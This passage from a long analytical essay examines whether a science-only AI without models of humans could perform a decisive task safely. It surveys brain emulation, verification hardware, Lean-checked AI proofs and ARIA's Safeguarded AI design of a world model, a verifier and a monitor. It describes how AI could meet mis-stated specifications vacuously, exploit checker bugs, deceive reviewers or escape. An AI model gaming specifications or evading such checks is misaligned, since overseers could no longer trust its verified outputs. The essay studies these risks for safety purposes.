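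The field is still far from mapping a human brain. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a map of a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

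A map of a brain's wiring is also not enough to emulate it. Researchers mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* nearly forty years ago, but the best simulation of the worm can move and cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has simultaneously recorded every signal from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain, and that experts disagree about which biological details matter. Schons guessed that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s, but allowed for a further delay of 20 to 50 years. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and reported doubts about whether it was feasible or useful.

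Running the emulations would be another problem. The fifty researchers in Arbital's example each do 27 years of work in a day. By the forum post's estimate, emulations would run at up to about five times normal speed, each using some 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $40,000 an hour. At that speed, 27 years of work would take five and a half calendar years, and running all fifty researchers would cost about $96 billion. A STEM AI might design much faster hardware, but the developers of dangerous AI would want it too.

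The restriction on other AI would have to last through a year of building and five and a half years of thinking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations could matter only under a global moratorium, and models it with a constant risk of collapse. The chance that such a moratorium lasts the full six and a half years is 52 per cent if the average is ten years (e^(−6.5/10)), and 4 per cent if the average is two.

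Finally, people would have to judge whether an emulation is sane and still the same person. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a small variation in one gene can change how people think or feel. According to the forum post, an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane". Colleagues could interview it without help from an AI, though some faults might take months to appear. The operators would also have to keep the finished scans away from the STEM AI, because each scan is an extremely detailed model of a human.

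### Human cognitive enhancement

Instead of copying researchers, people could try to make living researchers more intelligent. The AI would provide a drug, a gene therapy or a brain implant. People would have to run the trials and decide who could have the treatment, and the enhanced researchers would then have to solve alignment.

Existing methods are far too weak for this. Stimulants only slightly improve the thinking of healthy people. Implants have let paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech, but they do not raise normal abilities. Choosing among embryos may raise a child's expected IQ by a few points, but the child will then need more than twenty years to become a researcher.

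Enhancement also conflicts with the restriction on human models. To design a treatment, the AI would need to know how changes in the brain affect reasoning, motivation and character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that small chemical changes can alter personality. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. A drug that raised test scores but weakened the patient's conscience would satisfy a specification that mentioned only the scores. Developers could limit the AI to a narrower problem, such as getting a chosen molecule from the blood into the brain, but human scientists would then have to find the molecule, which is probably the hardest part.

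### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects with each atom in a chosen place. The AI would design molecular machines and the tools for making them. People would have to build the first tools, test the products and decide what to make.

Scientists have been able to position single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM used a microscope's tip to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Chemists and protein designers can also make large molecules with an exact structure. But nobody has a machine that can build any desired solid object atom by atom.

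Such a machine would require very little knowledge of people, because engineers can specify a part's shape, strength and purity in physical terms. The engineers would need some biology to make sure the products were not poisonous. But the machine would not perform a decisive task by itself. Its owners could use it to make a brain scanner, but also weapons or the chips for a dangerous AI. If they built it without a plan for its use, they would have created the danger that Hubinger described and gained only a tool for some later task.

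### Hardware to verify AI agreements

If governments agree to limit AI, each needs a way to check that the others comply. A STEM AI might design chips that keep a reliable record of their use, seals that show whether anyone has opened a machine, or sensors that reveal what kind of computation a data centre is doing without exposing trade secrets. People would still have to negotiate the limits, install the devices, admit inspectors and respond to violations.

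Some of the parts exist, since many server processors can prove cryptographically which software they are running. However, in 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 worth of equipment. They needed physical access to the machines, which a government that wanted to cheat would also have. Designing hardware that survives such attacks would suit a STEM AI, because engineers can describe both the attack and the defence in terms of voltages, materials and codes.

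The inspection would not require much psychology either. Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips and has altered 1 per cent of them. Inspectors who examine 300 at random, and can recognise an altered chip, have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they would learn nothing about chips the country never declared. To find a secret data centre, they might need satellite pictures, sales records or an electrician who is willing to talk. Judging whether the electrician is lying requires knowledge of people, which human investigators can supply.

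Developing better tools for verifying an agreement, such as seals, is the candidate task best suited to a science-only AI. It could be decisive if the main obstacle to an agreement is that governments cannot check on one another, but it would not help much if the main obstacle is that one of them does not want to stop.

### Secure software

An AI could write programs together with machine-checked proofs that they behave as specified. People would have to write the specifications and replace the software that banks, hospitals and AI companies use now. The method already works on a small scale. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code, which took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a system with ten million lines would take more than 20,000 person-years, so automating the work would save a great deal of labor. AI systems in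 2026 can write many such proofs, but most software in use still has none.

Much of this security work requires no models of humans. For example, a rule that no program may read another program's memory is the same whoever the users are. But a proof about software assumes that the hardware works as described, and it cannot prevent an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Protecting people from such calls would take a system that models humans, or a procedure that does not rely on anyone's judgement, such as requiring two physical keys.

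Secure software could stop thieves from copying a powerful AI and make it harder for an escaped one to spread to other computers. It could also protect the devices that verify compliance with an agreement. It would not stop a company from building a dangerous AI on its own machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, secure software would be very welcome, but it would be decisive only if theft or escape were the main danger.

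### Making the world safe afterwards

In the discussion after Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, one participant argued that an advanced technology must be strategically useful, as nuclear weapons would have been to someone who invented them in 1800. Shah doubted that the inventor could have done much with them without already controlling a major power. Another participant imagined a magic map that destroys any city you press on, and could not see how to take over the world with it, even by causing enormous destruction. Someone else added that taking over would not be enough, because people could still build unsafe AI.

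The history of nuclear weapons supports this last objection. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from testing one four years later, even though the necessary factories were large and uranium was hard to obtain. An AI project can be easier to hide than a uranium plant, and being able to destroy a city does not help a country find a hidden project.

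An invention therefore has to keep others from building dangerous AI for long enough, or help people learn to build safe AI before someone builds a dangerous one. Giving its owner power is not enough. Verification hardware might hold others back, and emulated researchers might help people learn to build safe AI. The hardware could also help enforce the moratorium that the researchers need. But if the hardware depends on a treaty, governments may take years to sign it, even if a STEM AI designs the hardware in a week.

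## Machine-checked mathematics: a domain where the goal is already formal

Every task in the last section needs an AI with strong technical ability, and the two-step proposal assumes that developers can build one without human models. Mathematics is the best test of that assumption because a program can check a proof, whereas in most fields a person has to judge whether an AI's work is good. An AI can therefore practise on millions of problems without learning anything about what a reviewer likes.

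### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks a mathematical proof down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Someone writes a statement in Lean's language, and a person or an AI writes a proof of it. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step obeys the rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is wrong, regardless of whether the proof's writer was careful, honest or human. Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describes the kernel as the trusted part of the system and the proof as the untrusted part.

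New proofs can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems with more than 700 contributors. Translating an ordinary proof into a form that a computer can check used to be very slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines.

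The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they released a fix within an hour of the formal bug report. Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by checking a proof with several independently written kernels, since a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each one.

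### From bare rules to human text

AlphaZero learned board games from the rules alone, but mathematics is harder to learn this way. A game always ends, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. An AI that starts from the axioms of arithmetic could keep proving sums like 2 + 3 = 5 forever. If it tries something harder, it usually gets no reward, because Lean accepts only complete proofs.

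Researchers have tried to make provers less dependent on human mathematics. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes DeepHOL Zero, a prover trained on a library of theorems without seeing any of the human proofs. It outperformed provers trained only on human proofs and came close to one that learned from both human proofs and its own attempts. But people had still chosen and stated the theorems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia et al., 2024) describes a system that started with only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic, invented its own conjectures and learned to pose ones that were hard but provable. It improved, but its mathematics remained elementary.

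Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used much more human material. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). They first trained a network on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. A language model translated each of about a million problems from ordinary language into many Lean versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements.

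At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand so that AlphaProof would work on the right ones. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. For the most difficult problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. A second system solved a geometry problem, bringing DeepMind's total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed days for some problems, far longer than the human contestants had.

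The general language models behind the results of 2026 have had the most human input of all.

| System | What people supplied | What counted as success in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Winning |
| Poesia and colleagues' system | Axioms | A checked proof |
| DeepHOL Zero | Axioms and a library of stated theorems | A checked proof |
| AlphaProof | Mathematical text, code, proof steps and a million problems | A checked proof or disproof |
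| General language models | Human text of almost every kind | Not fully disclosed |

AlphaProof is the most interesting case for the proposal because it was trained on text written by people, but its reward did not depend on their approval. Training therefore put far less pressure on it than on a chat assistant to learn how to please a reader, although some of that text must have contained clues about how mathematicians explain and persuade.

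### The results of 2026

On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in a blog post of the same title by Willison (2026), a group of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean.

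In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45 per cent came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned readers not to assume that the code covers everything in the papers. He counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

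Later that month an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", and asks whether any choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs a time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed positive number *c*. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new method's time as roughly

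exp(n / √(log n)).

Since √(log n) keeps growing, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any value of *c*, which refutes the hypothesis. The refutation came with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow called it the week's big news in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A post on the same blog four days later refers to recent results by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

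On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and in this case the human expert contributed a good deal. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he describes choosing the problem setting and combining two ideas from a simpler case, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

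The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, and nobody had read it. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) puts the written versions at more than 250,000 pages. Confirming that the proof was correct took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy in case the original code contained something malicious.

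Understanding the proof is taking longer. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. This is encouraging for the two-step proposal, because operators could safely rely on a proof that nobody understands, provided that they understand the statement it proves.

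### What the developers disclosed about training

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that its October results came from an internal frontier model and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning but did not describe the training data. The model writes whole papers in English, so it has certainly learned from a great deal of human text, but outsiders cannot tell how much of its ability came from that text and how much from practice on problems that a program could check.

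Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year with Alpöge on questions related to the Navier–Stokes problem, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but by his account it did not answer the question about training. If the model had learned from the drafts, its success would be partly due to unpublished human work on a related problem.

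Claude, too, is a general assistant that Anthropic trained on human text and human judgements, so none of the year's famous results came from a system even close to being free of human models.

### Whether the human text was necessary

These results do not show that a system must learn from human text to do mathematics at this level. Developers already had strong language models, so they had little reason to start again from the axioms. DeepHOL Zero did nearly as well without human proofs, which is modest evidence that they can be replaced. But it worked on theorems that people had already proved, in a library that people had arranged so that each theorem built on earlier ones.

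The Riemann proof shows how much a system starting from nothing would have to rediscover. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People wrote this knowledge down, but it is about numbers, so a system could learn all of it without learning human psychology, such as how to calm an angry customer. The proposal requires developers to leave out the psychology but lets them keep the theorems, so its prospects depend on whether developers can separate the two.

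Formal libraries offer one way to separate mathematics from information about people. Lean code contains few jokes, apologies or appeals to the reader, and a program could strip out the comments and the mathematicians' names. Until recently there was too little of this code to train on. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis bring the total to about 32 million. If each line holds 20 tokens, that makes about 650 million tokens, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the text that AlphaProof started with. But Hales describes a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and its founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be far more than AlphaProof had. Most of that code would come from language models that know a great deal about people, so a system without human models would be trained mostly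 on the output of systems that have them.

Such a system might still be worse at research. The leading models plan in ordinary language and may have learned useful general habits from human writing, such as trying a simpler case before a hard one or noticing that an approach has stalled. To measure this part of the loss in capability, developers could train two systems with the same amount of computation, one on formal code alone and the other on human text as well, and give both the same unsolved problems. A large gap would make the restriction much harder to maintain in a competitive industry, while a small one would be the best evidence yet for the proposal's first assumption.

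Mathematics is also the field where the restriction matters least. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that an AI that knows its reviewers can get bad work past them. In formal mathematics, a proof checker's kernel checks each step, so knowing mathematicians' weaknesses would not help an AI get a false step accepted. That knowledge could help only where people still have to judge something themselves, which is mostly the statement being proved.

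### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author forgot to require that a, b and c be positive. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. An AI that tried would fail, or would point out that zeros are a counterexample.

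A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose that someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A correct version is:

for every N there is a p such that p > N, and p and p + 2 are both prime.

Suppose the person writes this instead:

for every N there is a p such that, if p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

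An AI can now choose p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept a one-line proof that establishes nothing about twin primes. The AI could produce it without intending to cheat, by finding the shortest proof of the statement it was given.

A statement's meaning can also change while its visible text stays the same. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign so that it multiplied, and Lean then accepted a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. Mathematicians now use a tool called Comparator to prevent this. According to its page on Reservoir, the Lean package index, one file contains the trusted statement, another contains the proposed proof, and the user lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator catches changes an AI makes to the statement, but it cannot catch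 a mistake a person made when writing the trusted statement.

Long definitions make such errors more likely. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry into families. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions affect the meaning of the statement, and he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the most exotic groups. If each line had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be 43 per cent (1 − 0.9999⁵⁶⁰⁰). Buzzard's best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. Mathematicians already believed the theorem, and most mistakes in the definitions would have made the formal statement false. Operators who specify a new machine would lack this evidence, because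 they would not know in advance whether a correct specification could be met.

A statement can match its authors' wording exactly and still miss what people wanted. The official wording of the Navier–Stokes prize problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Many people were more interested in a fluid with no outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seems to qualify for the $1 million prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Experts had written the problem with great care and it had been public for 26 years, so it had received more scrutiny than most specifications of a decisive task would.

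### Whether any of the results was decisive

Yudkowsky gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an achievement that would not be decisive. The proof now exists, and his judgement looks right, because it has not made dangerous AI harder to build. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, found that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may be years away, if they ever come. The new method for 3-SAT is important in theory, but its advantage grows extremely slowly, since √(log n) only doubles when the number of variables goes from a thousand to a trillion.

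The success rate is also less useful for a decisive task than it looks. OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 per cent, and some of those were only partial solutions. That is an excellent record when any solution is welcome, but operators who needed to solve one particular problem, typical of the list, would have had about one chance in eleven. Their odds would be much better on a task that could succeed in several ways. If solving any one of ten such problems were enough, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 62 per cent chance of success.

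Secure software, one of the candidates in the last section, would benefit more directly, because proving that a program meets its specification uses the same tools as proving a theorem. For programs that act on the physical world, the operators would also need a formal description of whatever part of it the programs affect. Line counts exaggerate the gain in speed, since AI writes very long proofs. If the Fermat proof could be shortened as much as the Riemann proof was, it would come to about 58,000 lines. That would have taken more than two work-years at the pace of the Kepler project, so 11 days is still much faster.

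Yudkowsky did not find the Riemann proof reassuring. In the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind it should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not yet enough for a weapon. If he is right, the ability to perform a bounded technical task would also help developers who have accepted no restrictions, and the operators would have less time to choose the task and check its specification.

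## The Safeguarded AI programme: writing down goals for the physical world

The operators in the two-step proposal would have to specify machines that act on the world. This would be difficult because injuries and unfair power cuts, unlike prime numbers, have no agreed formal definitions. The fullest attempt to write such specifications is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research.

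David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to let people use very capable AI on power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, with a proof that the chance of serious harm was below an agreed limit. The programme is a good test of the proposal's fourth assumption, even though he did not aim to build AI without models of humans, because its teams had to find out how much of a physical task people can write down in advance.

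### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. One, the *world model*, is a mathematical account of what would happen after anything the AI might do. For a power grid, it would contain equations for generators, cables and batteries, and a range of values for each uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed. It needs only enough detail to express the specification.

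The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale. Near the bottom, human judges rate the system by intuition. In the middle, people write formal rules for a few limited properties. A specification at the top would cover everything humans might want in every context, and writing it would be about as hard as achieving value alignment.

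The *verifier* produces evidence that the AI's output meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. Ideally the evidence is a formal proof, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such evidence, because testers can try only some of the possible cases. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

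Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, turned these components into a procedure he called a "gatekeeper".

1. Specialists and AI assistants write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change.
2. Developers train an AI controller for the job, and another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A simple program checks the proof, and the controller goes into service only if the proof is valid.
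4. A monitor then compares sensor readings with the world model. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller can take over.

The proof checker does the same job as Lean's kernel, and an AI cannot change its result through flattery either. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or whether anyone understands how the AI works. Knowledge of people could still help an AI at the first step, where people decide what the proof has to show.

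### Four requirements for a power grid

In April 2025 a ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal led to at least eight deaths. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that AI could help prevent such failures and make grids cheaper to run. Grid operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep spare power stations running. Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand.

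Dalrymple suggested that experts could turn rules such as "never let voltage drop below X level" into equations. Four requirements of this kind, with illustrative figures, might be:

1. **Frequency.** At every time t, 49.5 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5 hertz.
2. **Voltage.** At every substation s and every time t, V(s, t) is within 6 per cent of its normal value.
3. **Backup.** At every time t, the batteries hold enough energy to replace the largest running generator for 30 minutes.
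4. **Shortage.** If demand exceeds supply by M megawatts, disconnect districts whose total demand is at least M and as small as possible.

Engineers could check all four requirements with meters. But suppose the grid is 80 megawatts short on a winter evening, and the controller can disconnect either a suburb of 40,000 homes that is using 80 megawatts or an industrial estate that is using 100. Under the fourth requirement, the controller would have to disconnect the suburb, even if it contained a hospital or the same homes had lost power the night before.

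The operators could add rules that hospitals lose power last, that no district loses power twice in a week, and that residents get an hour's notice. To follow these rules, the controller would need a list of addresses and an outage schedule, but no model of human psychology. Someone has to decide who loses power first, but the controller can then look up that decision.

### What counts as harm

A more general rule would forbid the controller to harm anyone. Dalrymple's thesis contains a formula for this, which in words is roughly:

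P(someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

The rule compares the AI's action with doing nothing so that the AI isn't blamed for harm it didn't cause. On the winter evening, however, this comparison makes the rule useless. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, the whole region would lose power and everyone who relies on an electric ventilator would be harmed. Anyone harmed by a disconnection would then have been harmed anyway, so the AI would satisfy the rule whichever district it disconnected.

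The operators could instead compare the AI with the people who run the grid now. But a controller that saved a thousand patients would then break the rule if it harmed one who would have been safe under the human staff. The rule also needs a time period. A risk of one in 10,000 per year is small, but the same risk every hour adds up to a 58 per cent chance of harm within a year (1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰).

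"Harmed" still needs a definition. An hour without electricity is a nuisance in most homes but an emergency in a few. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases, and that any measurable substitute for it is subject to Goodhart's law. For example, if the rule were that no home may lose power for more than 60 minutes at a time, a controller could comply by restoring power for one minute in every hour. Residents would see the fault at once, but a controller with no model of them would have no basis for avoiding it.

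### Where the controller has to predict people

Some gaps are about prediction. Electricity demand depends on when people cook, go to bed and watch football. Dalrymple notes that forecasters still use human judgement about events such as major sports broadcasts. A controller that plans for demand therefore needs some model of human behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to an AGI. They suggest that the world model could instead list things people might do, without saying how likely each one is. The proof would then have to hold for everything on the list.

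Planning for a wide range of electricity demand, instead of modelling the people who create it, costs money. Suppose a controller with a good forecast expects demand of 35 gigawatts tomorrow evening, give or take one, while a controller without a forecast can assume only that demand will be between 30 and 40. To be safe, the second controller needs five gigawatts of reserve above the midpoint instead of one. If reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour, the extra four gigawatts cost about £350 million a year. On these invented figures, this capability cost is more than a tenth of what National Grid spends on balancing.

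Using a simple curve of past demand would avoid most of this expense. The curve is a model of humans, but a crude one that covers millions of people at once and would not help an AI deceive a reviewer. Yudkowsky's whitelist could reasonably include it.

The cautious method works for a grid because physics limits what people can do to it. A house can't draw more current than its fuse allows, whatever the residents are thinking. The method would work much less well for a system that gives advice, since people can respond to advice in too many ways for a useful proof to cover them all.

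### What the operators have to supply

Few people understand both power engineering and formal logic, and writing requirements for a real grid takes knowledge of both. The languages for writing such requirements were also unfinished when the programme began. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects includes 22 on the theory behind these languages. Vanessa Kosoy, who had warned that "without undesirable side effects" is harder to define than it sounds, leads one of the projects.

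The work is also slow. A call for proposals from August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects lasting 12 to 15 months. Teams would draft models and specifications by hand, starting with simple test problems, and find out what customers needed. ARIA chose nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reports that one team studied the supply of medicines and interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, a modest number for an industry of this size. When a machine lacks knowledge of people, interviewers have to gather that knowledge and write down what they can.

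The people affected may disagree. For example, if householders, manufacturers and commuters had to decide whose power to cut first, each group might want to protect its own supply.

| Group | First to lose power | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householders | Factories | Railways | Homes |
| Manufacturers | Railways | Homes | Factories |
| Commuters | Homes | Factories | Railways |

Two out of three groups would cut power to factories before railways, two would cut railways before homes, and two would cut homes before factories. Majority voting therefore can't rank the three, and better engineering can't change that. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams working on social and legal questions, including one at the University of Warwick on combining people's safety preferences. Their methods may produce a procedure that everyone accepts, but some group will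 still lose power first.

Unnoticed errors are probably the most dangerous part of the burden. Suppose the frequency requirement refers to a meter reading, and the meter sticks at 50 hertz. The controller would keep meeting its specification while the real frequency fell, and the first sign of trouble might be a blackout. As with the badly stated twin-prime theorem, a requirement that is too weak makes the proof easier, so a successful proof wouldn't expose the mistake.

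### Letting an AI draft the specification

AI assistants could do much of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the assistants could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases in which two candidates give different results. In the winter evening example, an assistant might compare "disconnect the fewest megawatts" with "disconnect the fewest homes" and show the operators that the first would cut off the suburb and the second would cut off the industrial estate. If the operators chose the second, the assistant might point out that a factory on the estate makes oxygen for hospitals, and the operators could add an exception.

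People find it much easier to judge such cases than to read formulas. In Shah's terms, each answer supplies up to one bit of information, so ten answers could be enough to choose among 1,024 specifications. This works only if at least one of those specifications is good and the assistant asks about differences that matter.

An assistant with no model of people could ask thousands of useless questions, such as whether to disconnect one street two milliseconds before another. It would need to model people's concern for patients to ask about the oxygen factory. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's doubt that a machine could write specifications without modelling humans. But a drafter with good human models could write a bad rule that reviewers like. The audit problem would then return when specifications are written, and a proof checker can't help at that stage.

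Dalrymple's thesis suggests a partial answer. It limits the assistants that draft models and specifications to roughly human ability, while the AI that searches for proofs and the controller may be far more capable. The two-step proposal could divide the work in the same way, with weaker assistants that understand people helping the operators write the specification and a stronger system without that understanding carrying it out.

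ARIA did not plan to keep human models out of the stronger system. In Dalrymple's design, every AI component starts as a general frontier model, which has learned from human text. But Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proof-finding AI that would be given only mathematics and computer science and would interact only with a theorem prover. They expect it to have little information about the outside world and less scope to seek power.

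An assistant of human ability could still mislead a tired reviewer. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, wrote *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026. She expects human effort to shift towards checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and she wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. One of the open questions she lists is how far the programme's benefits depend on the AI assistants themselves being aligned.

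### Whether the guarantees mean anything

A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose each step is one minute and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then 99.86 per cent for a day but only 59 per cent for a year, and these figures are only as reliable as the estimate of ε. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Repeated verification helps only if someone also checks the world model against new observations, because 365 daily guarantees of 99.86 per cent still combine to 59 per cent for the year.

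They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a hostile AI needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong, using a model that people can audit.

Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes those assumptions visible. A regulator who reads that the proof depends on working meters can ask what happens if a meter sticks. This is a good reason to write the model down, even for someone who doesn't believe the final percentage.

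Other sceptics accept that guarantees are possible but expect them to cost too much. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most of the cost is one-time. After people have specified a grid and built the tools, verifying the next controller against the same specification should be much cheaper. There is also some demand for such guarantees. Their absence has kept grid companies from adopting AI that coordinates large numbers of small devices, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page about one of the funded projects.

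### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA had planned to test these points in practice. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning and about £8 million for a second phase of applications. Its most ambitious goal was to have a real operator using a certified system by 2028.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the latest frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to its mathematical tools and later also cancelled the second phase of physical applications. ARIA had assumed that powerful AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but concluded that this was wrong.

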